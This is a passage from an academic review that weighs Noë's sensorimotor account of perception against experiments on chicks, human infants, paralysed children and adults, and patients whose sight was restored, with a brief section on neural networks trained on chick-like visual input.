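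They propose that these neurons compute the difference between an excitatory signal from running and an inhibitory signal from the moving image. In a simplified version, a mouse runs at speed *v*, the walls move past at speed *f*, and the neuron's response is *wv* − *f*, or zero if that is negative. If the weight *w* settles at the value that best predicts *f* from *v*, it will be 1 in the coupled group, since the two speeds are equal. When a mouse in this group runs at 10 cm per second and the walls stop, the response jumps from 0 to 10. In the uncoupled group, running speed doesn't predict wall speed, so the best weight is 0 and the neuron doesn't respond when the walls stop.

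This is a plausible way for a brain to store a little sensorimotor knowledge, and the experiment partly supports Noë by showing that a mouse needs the right movement history to acquire it. But running in the uncoupled mice's tunnel made no difference to what they saw, and their neurons reflected that. They hadn't lost anything that would have been useful there. The recordings also didn't test whether the mice could perceive whole or hidden objects. The experiment supports the movement-history claim as an account of how animals learn to predict the visual effects of running, but it leaves open whether they need such predictions to see.

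### Chicks and partly hidden shapes

Kittens need time in the light before they avoid a drop. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that kittens kept in the dark for their first 27 days showed no preference between the shallow and deep sides at first, but caught up after about a week of light. In the same research, none of the chicks, which walk within hours of hatching, crossed to the deep side. So young chicks respond to depth with very little experience of moving and seeing together, though not necessarily with none.

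Chicks are also convenient because they imprint. Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object and tries to stay near it, so an experimenter can later offer it a choice of objects to test which one it treats as the same. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara used imprinting to test amodal completion. They raised each chick alone with a red cardboard triangle. On the third day of life, the chick chose between two versions of the triangle. One had a bar across it, so the triangle could continue behind the bar. The other consisted of separate pieces of the triangle. The chicks went to the partly hidden triangle.

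Regolin and Vallortigara also raised chicks with a triangle that was always partly hidden. These chicks later preferred a complete triangle to one in pieces, although they had never seen a complete one. If they had stored only the visible red patches, they should have preferred the pieces, so they probably saw the triangle as whole from the start.

The result is evidence against the idea that animals learn completion through long experience of uncovering things by their own movement. Brief experience might still be enough, because the chicks could walk around the cage and watch the bar cover and uncover parts of the triangle. Because the experiment used flat cardboard, it also doesn't show whether chicks see solid objects as having backs.

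### Recognising an object from new sides

Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, has gone further in controlling what chicks see. His group hatches them in darkness and moves them to a chamber that is empty except for two display screens. The only object the chicks ever see is a virtual one on these screens. Cameras record each chick day and night, so the researchers can measure how long it spends near each screen.

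In an experiment Wood published in 2013, each chick saw one object turn back and forth through 60 degrees. During its second week of life, the chick had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one, with the familiar object shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks usually recognised the familiar object from the new viewpoints, even when the new view looked less like what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

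The chicks were free to walk about, but walking could not show them another side of the object, because moving to one side of a flat screen only makes the picture look narrower. All the information about the object's other sides came from its turning, which the chicks didn't control. The experiment is thus a real-life version of the argument that expecting an object to turn can replace expecting to walk round it. It counts against the claim that a creature must actively explore an object to recognise it from new angles. Whether a chick that had never moved at all could do this is unknown.

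The varied-views claim fits these results better, although the learner doesn't have to see the object from all sides, since sixty degrees of rotation was enough. In later work, Wood and Samantha Wood found that chicks that saw an object change smoothly learned to recognise it across views, while chicks that saw its views in an unnatural, jumbled sequence did not. Seeing an object from many angles is apparently not enough unless the chick can see how each view leads to the next.

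A chick might recognise an object from a new side without seeing it as solid or having any sense of its back, by responding to features that stay roughly constant as the object turns. Wood's results are therefore strong evidence about recognition but only indirect evidence about volumetric completion.

### Machines given the same views

Because the chicks' visual world is so simple, Wood's group can rebuild it in a video-game engine and give a machine much the same visual input. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood moved a simulated agent through a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded the images from its camera. They used the recordings, without labels, to train vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images. The networks learned to give similar internal codes to images that came close together in time, which usually show the same thing from slightly different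 positions.

The networks then solved the same recognition task as the chicks. They had never controlled the camera and received no signal about its movement, so they were more like the passive kitten than the active one. If a network can learn to recognise an object across views this way, controlling one's own movement isn't necessary for that ability, which gives some support to the varied-views claim.

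The comparison between the networks and the chicks is loose because their tests differed. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal codes using labelled examples, whereas a chick walks to the object it prefers. The labels may have given the network help that the chicks didn't have.

Also in 2023, Wood's group put simulated agents in the virtual chamber and let them control their own movement. The agents learned by reinforcement, with rewards for curiosity rather than for recognising anything. Like imprinted chicks, they came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar viewpoints. Nearly all the chicks did better. This shows that moving oneself isn't enough, and that something else in the chick accounts for its success. Comparing the agents with the networks trained on recordings doesn't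 show that moving oneself hinders learning, because the two learned by different methods.

### Chicks and hidden objects

Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara tested object permanence in 2011. Each chick grew up with a small object and learned to follow it behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick faced two screens of different height, width or slant, only one of which could have hidden it. Chicks chose that screen. If they had remembered only that the object had vanished, they would have had no reason to prefer either screen, so they must have kept some record of the object's size and expected it to take up space.

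Some of the chicks had never been able to touch or peck the object, and they did just as well. This result is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that a young creature builds its idea of a lasting object by handling things.

Wood's group, working with Elizabeth Spelke and Tomer Ullman, then tried to teach chicks that hidden objects don't behave normally. In experiments reported in 2024, some chicks grew up in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, yet still succeeded on tests of object permanence. Others saw an object go out of view in one place and turn up in another thousands of times, and never saw a hidden object stay where it should. They still went to where the object ought to have been, as chicks raised with normal events did. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching.

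If that is right, then neither the movement-history claim nor the varied-views claim is true of object permanence in chicks. The result from the first group of chicks has another possible explanation. A chick loses sight of an object when it turns its head away and finds it again when it turns back, so it could have learned from its own movements that things persist while it isn't looking, as Gibson's principle of reversible occlusion would suggest. The teleporting object makes this explanation less plausible, since the chick would have had to give more weight to what it learned from turning its head than to thousands of direct observations of what happens behind screens.

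The know-how claim is much harder to test with chicks because they may hatch with sensorimotor knowledge, which would be useful to a bird that has to follow its mother within a day of hatching. To test whether object permanence depends on that knowledge, an experimenter would have to disrupt it, for instance by making the virtual world shift the wrong way whenever the chick moved, and see whether the chick still went to the correct screen.

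## Studies of infants before and after they can move

Chicks walk so soon after hatching that it is hard to find out what they see before they have moved about. Human infants are better suited to testing the movement-history claim because they look at the world for months before they can do much in it. *Object Exploration and Manipulation in Infants at Typical vs. Elevated Likelihood*, a 2024 review, reports that babies start moving an arm towards things at about eight days old but lack a stable base for reaching until their trunk control improves, from about four months. Most babies sit unaided at around six months and crawl two or three months later.

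### What looking times can show

Babies can't describe what they see, so researchers time how long they look. They show a baby the same display repeatedly until it loses interest (habituation), then show it two test displays in turn. Babies usually look longer at something new, so the display a baby looks at longer is probably the one that differs more from what the baby thought it was seeing before.

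Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used a version of the habituation method that many later studies followed. They opened a curtain on the display and closed it when the baby had looked away for two seconds. They moved on to the test once the baby's looking time over three trials had fallen to half of what it was over the first three. They noticed that some of the short looks that end the habituation phase are short by chance, so the next look will tend to be longer even if the baby notices nothing new. They therefore relied on comparisons between groups of babies who had first seen different things.

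Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Babies who haven't finished taking in a display sometimes prefer to keep looking at it, so a long look can mean that a display is familiar rather than new. Some displays hold attention for reasons unrelated to the question, and babies look two or three times longer at moving things than at still ones. Groups are small, often 12 to 16 babies, and many babies don't finish. In Kellman and Spelke's first experiment, 11 of 43 dropped out, mostly because they became fussy. A long look also shows at most that a baby noticed a difference, not what it experienced.

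### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke used the method to study amodal completion. They showed 16 babies, about four months old, a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Then they took the block away and showed the babies either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. When they first saw the broken rod, the babies looked for 32.2 seconds longer than they had on the last habituation trial. For the complete rod, the increase was 0.6 seconds. So they apparently treated the complete rod as familiar and the gap as new. Another 16 babies, who had first seen the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, showed no preference.

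The effect was large on the first pair of test trials, where the two looking times differed by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, but there was no reliable difference on the second pair.

The babies seemed to see the rod as one object only when its two visible ends moved together. When the rod stayed still, they looked equally at both test displays, although the visible ends had the same colour and lined up. They seemed to think the rod continued behind the block, without any definite idea of how. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, found that movement in any direction had this effect, including towards the baby and away again. The babies in these studies couldn't yet crawl or reach for objects, so Kellman and Spelke rejected Piaget's view that seeing objects depends on coordinating one's actions.

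A baby who moves past a stationary rod gets much the same shifting image as a baby who sits still while the rod moves. In *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) separated the two cases by putting 32 babies, on average 118 days old, in a chair that an experimenter pushed from side to side. For half of them, the rod stayed still while the chair travelled 43 cm, so the rod shifted against the block by 8.9 degrees, as much as in the original experiment. For the other half, a hidden bar joined the rod to the chair, so the rod moved but kept almost the same position relative to the baby.

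The babies whose rod really moved saw it as one thing, and 14 of the 16 looked longer at the broken rod. Only 8 of the 16 babies who moved past a still rod did, as expected by chance. These babies seem to have taken the rod to be stationary, judging by how long they looked at it during habituation: 5.8 seconds per trial, compared with 12.8 seconds when the rod moved. At four months, babies can apparently tell a moving object from a view that changes because they are moving themselves.

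This result partly supports Noë, because these babies seemed to have some grasp of how their own motion changes the view, as his know-how claim requires. But the changes in view as they moved past the rod did not help them see it as whole, whereas Noë's account of the tomato suggests that such changes should be especially useful. Kellman and colleagues' explanation is that when you move, all surfaces at the same distance shift together, whether or not they belong to one object, but separate things seldom move rigidly together by themselves. A defender of Noë could reply that the experimenter moved the babies, and that movements they made themselves might have helped more.

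### Newborns and two-month-olds

Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) describe an experiment in which newborns did the opposite, looking longer at the complete rod as if they had seen two separate pieces. Johnson (2010), in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World*, reports that two-month-olds had no preference until researchers revealed more of the rod by using a shorter block or cutting gaps in it. The two-month-olds then responded as four-month-olds do, but the same changes made no difference to newborns. Babies seem to learn to see partly hidden things as whole during their first two months.

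Another possibility is that newborns can complete objects but don't register the rod's smooth movement. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, tested babies with an average age of 72 hours using stroboscopic motion, in which the object jumps from place to place instead of gliding. These newborns saw one connected object. They had been awake for perhaps 20 hours in total, many of them spent feeding, which left very little time to learn by looking around. Valenza (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, found further evidence using a rod behind an illusory rectangle, and concluded that the ability works from birth under the right conditions.

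Even so, a few weeks later, eye movements seem to be linked to whether babies see the rod as one object. Johnson's group recorded where three-month-olds looked while they watched the rod and block. The babies who later responded as if they had seen one rod had looked back and forth between its visible ends more often than the others. Johnson et al. (2008) base a model of how completion develops on this kind of scanning.

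In a 2006 study by Dima Amso and Johnson, the babies who saw one rod were also better at finding an odd item among many others in a separate task. Johnson argues from this that skill in directing the eyes leads to improvement across several tasks. But a general improvement in attention could produce the better scanning, the better searching and the perception of a single rod, so the result doesn't show that scanning makes babies see the rod as whole.

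### The swinging screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test of object permanence that doesn't require reaching. They showed 21 babies, on average five months and 12 days old, a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. When the babies lost interest, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped on touching it and swung back. In the other the screen kept going, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this effect with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it.

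The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though it showed the full swing they had grown tired of. A control experiment with the box beside the screen, out of its way, suggested that they didn't simply prefer the longer swing.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with 24 babies of about four and a half months, half of whom saw the screen swing with no box. The box was 25 cm tall and its front stood 10 cm behind the hinge, so the screen should have met it about 22 degrees past the vertical. In the possible event, the screen stopped there, at 112 degrees. The babies who had seen the box looked longer when the screen went on to 180 degrees than when it stopped at 112, and those who had seen no box looked equally at the two swings. If Baillargeon's interpretation is right, the babies who saw the box remembered roughly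 where it was, because a baby who remembered only that there was a box somewhere would have no reason to find the full swing odd. At three and a half months, only the babies who habituated quickly showed the effect.

Critics think novelty, familiarity and movement explain these results. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) habituated 36 babies to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. They then showed every baby all three events and a short swing with no block. They concluded that looking times depended on how new or familiar an event was to the baby. In 1999, Susan Rivera and two colleagues had run a study without the habituation phase. Their babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not anything was in its way, which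 suggests that babies prefer to watch more movement.

The critics still have to explain why Baillargeon's babies looked equally at the two swings when there was no box. They can answer that a box gives babies more to take in, and that babies who are still taking in a scene tend to prefer its familiar part, here the full swing. This explanation is plausible enough that the swinging-screen experiment alone can't show that babies of this age expect hidden things to persist.

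### Following a ball behind a box

According to Bremner, Slater and Johnson's *Perception of Object Persistence*, a dominant account of these experiments is that babies use innate core knowledge to reason about hidden objects. Johnson prefers to explain the results by what babies gradually learn to see. His group showed babies a ball that moved back and forth, passing behind a box on the way. In tests like those with the rod, six-month-olds responded as if they had seen one continuous path, and four-month-olds as if they had seen two separate ones.

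The four-month-olds did better when the box was barely wider than the ball, or when the ball sped up behind it and so was hidden for less time. A narrower box did not help two-month-olds. If four-month-olds already applied a general rule that objects travel along unbroken paths, the width of the box should have mattered less. A defender of core knowledge could, however, attribute the difference to their short memories.

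Johnson, Amso and a colleague then tested whether babies could learn to follow the ball. Before training, four-month-olds looked ahead to the far side of the box no more often than when the ball reappeared on a random side. After four trials of watching the ball with no box in the way, they looked ahead more often. They improved even if the training ball moved up and down and the test ball moved side to side, so they had not merely practised a sideways eye movement. The improvement was gone half an hour later unless they saw one more training trial first.

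This experiment is better evidence than the swinging-screen study of what babies need in order to learn about hidden objects, because the experimenters changed the babies' experience instead of comparing babies who already differed. It shows that babies who can't yet crawl or handle things properly can learn to anticipate a hidden object by watching. They followed the ball with their eyes, but their actions didn't affect where it went or whether the box hid it.

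### Why babies search so late

Even if babies expect a hidden toy to persist at four or five months, they don't lift a cloth to find one until about nine months. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest this is because searching takes two coordinated actions, moving the cloth and then grasping the toy, and babies can't plan such a sequence until about that age. Piaget had observed this limit on planning in separate work on the development of action.

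But planning can't be the whole explanation. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and three colleagues taught seven-month-olds to retrieve a distant toy, for example by pulling the towel it rested on. The babies did this more often when they could see the toy than when a screen hid it, although both cases required the same steps. Perhaps babies' memory of a hidden object is at first strong enough to affect where they look but too weak to guide what they do. Johnson adds that remembering an object for a few seconds falls well short of what Piaget meant by full object permanence.

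Moving about does seem to help babies search. In 1988 Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos compared babies of about eight and a half months who crawled on hands and knees, babies who couldn't crawl but got about in wheeled walkers, and babies who did neither. The crawlers and the walker users were better at finding hidden objects than the third group. Because the walker users couldn't yet crawl, their success is harder to attribute to a more mature body, though their parents had chosen to put them in walkers and may have differed in other ways.

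Kermoian and Campos also found that babies who crawled on their bellies, for however many weeks, did no better than babies who couldn't crawl. The belly crawlers moved themselves, so self-movement alone can't explain the other crawlers' advantage. Belly crawling takes effort and keeps the head low, which may leave babies little attention for where things are. This fits the kitten experiments, in which animals with something to watch learned about depth without walking.

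### The backs of solid objects

Soska and Johnson (2008), in *Development of Three-Dimensional Object Completion in Infancy*, tested whether babies perceive the unseen back of a solid object. They showed 24 babies of four and six months a computer-generated wedge that turned 15 degrees to each side, so its back never came into view. The babies then saw a solid wedge and a hollow shell, made only of the sides they had seen, each turn all the way round. The six-month-olds looked longer at the shell, as if they had expected a solid object, and the four-month-olds had no preference. Johnson reports that with a more complicated, L-shaped block, both boys and girls preferred the hollow version at nine and a half months, but only boys did at six months. He suggests that babies may succeed by mentally rotating the object, a task at which males have some advantage.

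Soska, Adolph and Johnson (2010), in *Systems in Development*, then asked what changes between four and six months. They gave 28 babies, aged 4.7 to 7.4 months, the wedge test. They also let each baby play with four toys for a minute each, and counted how often the baby turned a toy over, ran its fingers over the toy or passed it from hand to hand, with and without looking at it. Parents reported how long their baby had been able to sit. Ten of the babies could sit without using their hands for support.

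On average, the babies spent 52.7% of their looking time on the hollow wedge, barely more than half, but individual babies ranged from 29.8% to 77.8%. The researchers looked for what predicted these differences by adding one set of measurements at a time to a statistical model:

| Measurement, in the order added | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 3.5% |
| Time spent sitting propped on the hands | 13.2% |
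| Time spent sitting unaided | 13.6% |
| How often the baby dropped toys | 0.2% |
| Handling toys without looking | 4.7% |
| Handling toys while looking | 29.3% |

Only sitting unaided and handling toys while looking at them made a statistically significant contribution. Sitting explained only another 0.6% when the researchers entered it last, after handling, so it seems to matter because it frees the hands.

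Together, the measurements explained 64.6% of the variation, but this figure is inflated because the model used ten predictors for 28 babies. Ten random predictors would explain about 37% on average. The standard correction lowers the 64.6% to about 44%. Another 19 babies took part but didn't provide usable data, often because they didn't complete one of the two tasks. The association is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

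A correlation like this can't show that handling toys teaches babies about backs. Babies who already expect a toy to have a back have more reason to turn it over. Or a baby whose brain is maturing faster may both sit and see solid shapes earlier. Soska and colleagues take the fact that age explained little as evidence against maturation and general visual experience as explanations. But age is a poor measure of either, because babies mature at different speeds and some see adults turn toys in front of them far more often than others do.

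Experiments that change what babies can do are more convincing, though they have tested abilities other than seeing whole objects. Woods and Wilcox (2013), in *Posture support improves object individuation*, studied whether babies use differences in pattern to tell objects apart. Looking at and handling the objects beforehand helped 6.5-month-olds but not 5.5-month-olds, who had more trouble staying upright while they did it. Younger babies did better when fully supported, so a baby's posture can limit what it learns from objects. But babies who handle things get both touch and new views, and the result doesn't show which helped.

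Head-mounted cameras show roughly what babies see in everyday life. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, summarise recent findings that children get dense and varied visual experience of a fairly small number of objects and places. In 2019 Lauren Slone, Linda Smith and Chen Yu reported that 15-month-olds who created more varied views of toys by handling them learned more words over the next six months. These studies show that babies produce many of the views they learn from, but not that the same views would teach a baby less if someone else turned the toy.

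### What comes before movement and what improves with it

| Ability | Earliest evidence | Link with the baby's own movement |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a partly hidden, moving rod as one thing | A few days old in special displays, otherwise two to four months | At three months, goes with looking back and forth between the visible ends |
| Expecting a briefly hidden object to persist | 3.5 to 5.5 months in disputed tests with a screen, about six months when following a ball | Improves when babies watch the object unhidden |
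| Seeing an object as solid, with a back | About six months | Goes with turning and fingering toys while looking at them |
| Finding a hidden object by hand | About nine months | Better in babies who crawl on hands and knees or use a walker |

If the movement-history claim means that babies must first have reached, sat or crawled, it is false for amodal completion, which they show before they can do any of these well. It is probably also false for following a briefly hidden object, since four-month-olds got better at this by watching. It could still be true for seeing solid objects, because that ability appears at about the age when babies begin to sit up and play with toys. Crawling begins too late to explain any ability in the table except searching by hand.

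These results are compatible with the claim if eye movements count as self-movement, since even newborns make them. Newborns saw a connected object at three days old, so amodal completion probably doesn't require long practice at looking around, but it could still require a short period of practice.

Counting eye movements as movement protects the claim, but an eye movement uncovers almost none of an object's far side, so it can't teach a baby that objects have backs. A baby needs to see the other sides to learn that. The studies of handling can't show whether babies need to turn the objects themselves, because the babies who turned toys more also saw more sides. Researchers could test this with a human version of the kitten carousel. One baby would turn toys over, a second would watch the same toys make the same turns, and both would then take the test with the hollow wedge.

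## Patients with little movement, newly restored sight or damaged visual pathways

People who lose the use of their limbs can still see, which they couldn't do if perception required moving the body. Illness and injury also produce cases that researchers could not ethically create, such as children who have never walked and adults who have only just begun to see.

### Paralysis and the inert perceiver

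Noë replies that his theory requires a perceiver to have certain skills, not to be using its muscles. People with quadriplegia can move their eyes and head, and can get about in a wheelchair. He puts more weight on their understanding, which paralysis doesn't remove. They grasp as well as anyone that turning the eyes to the left makes the scene sweep to the right across the visual field.

An observation by Helmholtz gives Noë some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people whose eyes are paralysed try to look to one side, the scene seems to jump in that direction. Suppose such a person tries to look 10 degrees to the right while a lamp is in view. If the eyes had turned, the image of a stationary lamp would have slid across the retina. Because they don't turn, the image stays where it was. During a real turn, the image would stay in place only if the lamp moved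 10 degrees to the right along with the eyes, and this is roughly what the person sees. The visual system therefore still applies the rule that links eye movements to changes in stimulation, even when the eyes don't move. But the person could already see the lamp before trying to look to the right, so the observation shows that they know the rule but doesn't show that seeing the lamp consists in using that knowledge.

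Noë's reply makes his theory hard to refute with paralysed adults, because paralysis does not erase what they have learned about how movement changes what they see. A critic would have to find someone who sees objects but never acquired this knowledge, and would need a sign of the knowledge other than the ability to see. One such sign is the apparent jump of the scene that Helmholtz described when a person tries to move a paralysed eye.

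Noë doubts that a completely inactive perceiver is possible. His argument starts from a real patient, Ian Waterman, who lost all sense of the position and movement of his body below the neck after a viral illness. Waterman's motor nerves were healthy, but at first he couldn't move. He later learned to control his limbs by watching them, and he falls down if the lights go out. Noë then imagines someone with the same loss who is also blind and deaf but has normal feeling in the skin. If you pressed a warm spoon against this person's thigh, Noë thinks they might feel only warmth, without feeling that anything was touching them or even that the warmth was in their leg. They couldn't pull the leg away or rub the spot, and their sensations would have no familiar connection with movement.

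This example conflicts with what Noë says about paralysis. Someone who fell ill as an adult, as Waterman did, would have spent years learning how sensations change with movement. If paralysed people keep that understanding, the imagined patient should keep it too. Noë's conclusion requires either a person who has been inert from birth or the claim that the knowledge fades with disuse. If it does fade, people who have been almost completely paralysed for decades should gradually get worse at seeing where things are, which researchers could check.

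The spoon example also concerns touch, where Noë's case is strongest. A hand meets the corners of a box one after another, so someone who couldn't tell how their hand was moving couldn't fit the corners together. Light from the whole front of the box, however, reaches the eye at once. An inert person with working eyes would therefore receive information about shape that the imagined patient lacks, and the example doesn't show that the inert person couldn't use it.

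### A woman who cannot move her eyes

Noë expects paralysis of the eyes to cause blindness, because an image that stays still on the retina fades. In *Saccades without eye movements*, Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay (1997) described a woman, A.I., who was born unable to move her eyes. They called her visual perception "surprisingly normal", and she could read at high speed. Most people read by making saccades, which are jumps of the eyes along the line, and pausing after each one. A.I. made similar jumps with her head.

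In a follow-up, *Using the eye-movement system to control the head*, Gilchrist, Brown and colleagues gave A.I. four standard tests of eye movements but recorded her head movements instead. Two of the tests measured how quickly she looked at a new target. People usually look sooner if the spot they were looking at vanishes just before the target appears, and later if something else appears far away at the same time. The other two tests involved looking away from a target on purpose, and the drop in sensitivity that normally accompanies a saccade. A.I. seems to control her head with the system that other people use to control their eyes.

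When A.I. looks around, her view changes somewhat differently from other people's. The eyes sit roughly 10 cm in front of the axis on which the head turns, so a 10-degree turn of the head moves them about 1.7 cm sideways, while a 10-degree turn of the eye moves the pupil by less than 2 mm. Whenever A.I. shifts her gaze, near things therefore move against far things much more than they do for someone who moves only their eyes. O'Regan and Noë hold that the sensorimotor contingencies of the eye help to make seeing what it is, yet hers differ from the usual ones and her perception is nearly normal. They could reasonably answer that the contingencies need only be broadly similar, since a turn to the right still moves the scene to the left. But then the theory can't depend much on the fine detail of how images shift.

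The case of A.I. also limits what one can conclude from Hein's kittens, which never learned to guide themselves with a surgically immobilised eye. In humans, at least, head movements can substitute for eye movements. A.I. had made head movements all her life, so her case doesn't count against the claim that perception requires a history of movement, if that claim allows any kind of movement.

### Children who have never crawled or walked

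Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the spinal nerve cells that control the muscles. In type 2, the intermediate form, symptoms begin between six and 18 months of age, and the children learn to sit but not to crawl or walk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, review three experiments from Rivière's laboratory on children with this form. None had ever crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair, but they could look around and reach well enough to search for things.

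In one experiment, 12 children with the disease, aged 30 months on average, saw a tray of several cups, one of which hid a small object. The experimenters turned the tray through 180 degrees before letting each child search. The children did as well as healthy children of the same age. With only 12 in each group, though, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations, so the children with the disease might have been somewhat worse.

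The next experiment, which James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported in *The C-not-B error* (2003), is more convincing because the children with the disease did better than the healthy children. The researchers moved a toy out of sight among three hiding places. The 14 children with spinal muscular atrophy, who were about 29 months old, usually searched in the right place, while the 14 healthy children tended to go straight to the last one. Rivière and Lécuyer suspected that the healthy children were answering too impulsively. When they changed the delay between hiding the toy and letting the children respond, the healthy children did much better. So the healthy children probably already had the ability to work out where the toy was, and the children who had never walked had it too.

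In the third experiment, French-speaking children with the disease understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did. They used these words better than the healthy children, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a child must walk or crawl to keep track of hidden things. Healthy babies who crawl on hands and knees do find hidden objects better than babies of the same age who don't, but crawling may only speed up an ability that children can also acquire in other ways. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two such ways. Children who can't fetch things become skilled at getting adults to move things for them, which may give them much of the information that other children get by exploring. They may also pay closer attention. In the three-place task, they were slower than healthy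 children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, which weak muscles alone wouldn't explain.

The children's symptoms appeared when they were at least six months old, and by then a baby has looked around a great deal and may have handled many toys. Babies begin to see solid objects as having backs at about six months, so the experiments can't show whether a child who had never turned a toy over would see them that way. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that the brains of children with the disease may develop differently.

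Children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, which is more severe, are closer to Noë's inert perceiver. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* lists a Brazilian study in which 12 of these children, aged three to four and a half, did worse than healthy children at matching pairs. The researchers attributed this to severe paralysis and poor speech, which limit how a child can interact with the world. But matching pairs is a different task from following a hidden object, and a child who can barely move or speak has few ways to show what they know.

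### Sitting and searching in infants with motor delays

Research on babies whose movement develops late seems at first to suggest that movement matters. In *Object Permanence and the Relationship to Sitting Development in Infants* (2022), Mihee An and colleagues tested 56 infants with motor delays (average age 10 months) and 36 typical infants (5.7 months) four times over six months. The infants with delays were behind for their age in object permanence, and they improved as they learned to sit.

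*A comparison of object permanence progression during sitting development*, a poster by An, Harbourne and colleagues, compared a smaller sample of 43 infants with delays and 29 typical infants, all just beginning to sit propped on their arms. The infants with delays were about five months older, but the two groups had similar object permanence scores, and both groups' scores rose over the following six months. Object permanence seemed to be linked to sitting rather than age.

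However, the scale that produced these scores mostly measures searching by hand. An infant could earn up to three points out of ten by following an object with its eyes or turning its body to see where it had gone. To score four, it had to try to get a toy out of a container, and higher scores required pulling away cloths and finding toys under cups. A baby who knew where the toy was but couldn't control its arms, or couldn't yet sit steadily enough to free its hands, would get a low score. Even typical babies start searching by hand months after they first seem to expect hidden things to persist.

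Boe and Harbourne grouped 37 infants by mild, moderate or significant motor delay and found differences in object permanence between the groups at all five tests over a year. This would be expected if moving helps babies learn about hidden objects. But motor delay often comes from a brain condition, which could also slow that learning. Spinal muscular atrophy damages nerve cells in the spinal cord, so studying it would separate the effects of movement from those of general development more cleanly, but An and colleagues left out infants with progressive disorders.

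### Sight after years of blindness

People who gain sight late have usually spent years walking about and handling things, but without learning how movement changes what reaches their eyes. Noë thinks they at first have visual sensations without seeing, a condition he calls experiential blindness and also attributes to people wearing inverting goggles. When a patient known as S.B. had his bandages taken off, he heard a voice, turned towards it and saw a blur. He realised it must be a face only because he knew voices come from faces. A month later he still didn't look around a room when he sat down. Virgil, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, saw a meaningless mixture of light, movement and colour until the surgeon spoke. Noë compares their impressions to the sounds of an unfamiliar language.

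Noë accepts that long blindness may have damaged the visual system itself, and later evidence strengthens this objection. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* compares two men, S.B. and M.M. S.B. lost his sight at 10 months and received a corneal graft after some fifty years of blindness; Noë mistakenly calls this a cataract operation. M.M. lost his sight at about three and received a stem-cell transplant in one eye at 46. Both men could recognise colours and simple shapes quite accurately, but had great difficulty with faces, everyday objects and depth. In *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex*, Fine, Wade and colleagues (2003) studied M.M. with visual tests and brain imaging, and found that the areas that usually handle faces and objects responded far less than normal.

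If M.M. had lacked only sensorimotor knowledge, he should have picked it up by looking around. People wearing inverting goggles recover most of their skilled movement within days. Seven years after his operation, M.M. still saw little fine detail and couldn't use his sight efficiently. Noë could reply that faces take longer to master than squares because their appearance changes in more complicated ways as you move past them. But damage to the visual system is a simpler explanation for such slow progress over seven years.

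Some newly sighted people also see more than Noë's description allows. According to *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, children are subject to certain visual illusions immediately after the operation, although researchers had commonly thought that such illusions depend on visual experience. An illusion is a mistaken impression of how things are, so someone who had only sensations could not be subject to one. The children also learn within days, or sooner, to match what they see to what they have felt.

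A person can learn to use their sight well even after years of blindness. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* describes S.R.D., a woman in India who was born with dense cataracts and had surgery at 12. Twenty years later her sight was still blurred, but she did well on complex visual tasks. On face-matching tests she got 28 out of 36 right, while people with normal vision who saw equally blurred pictures got between 31 and 34. Researchers did not follow her during those years, so nobody knows whether she learned to see by moving around or by watching things.

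### Shapes that move

Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at MIT, founded Project Prakash to treat blind children and young people in India and to study how they learn to see. He, Yuri Ostrovsky and three colleagues followed three patients from soon after treatment and published the results in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*. In the table, 20/120 means that the person must be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out from 120 feet.

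| Patient | Age at treatment | Treatment | Sight afterwards | Common objects named from 50 still pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.K. | 29 | Glasses, because he had no working lenses in his eyes | 20/120 | 26% |
| J.A. | 13 | Cataract surgery | 20/80 | 34% |
| P.B. | 7 | Cataract surgery | 20/100 | 18% |

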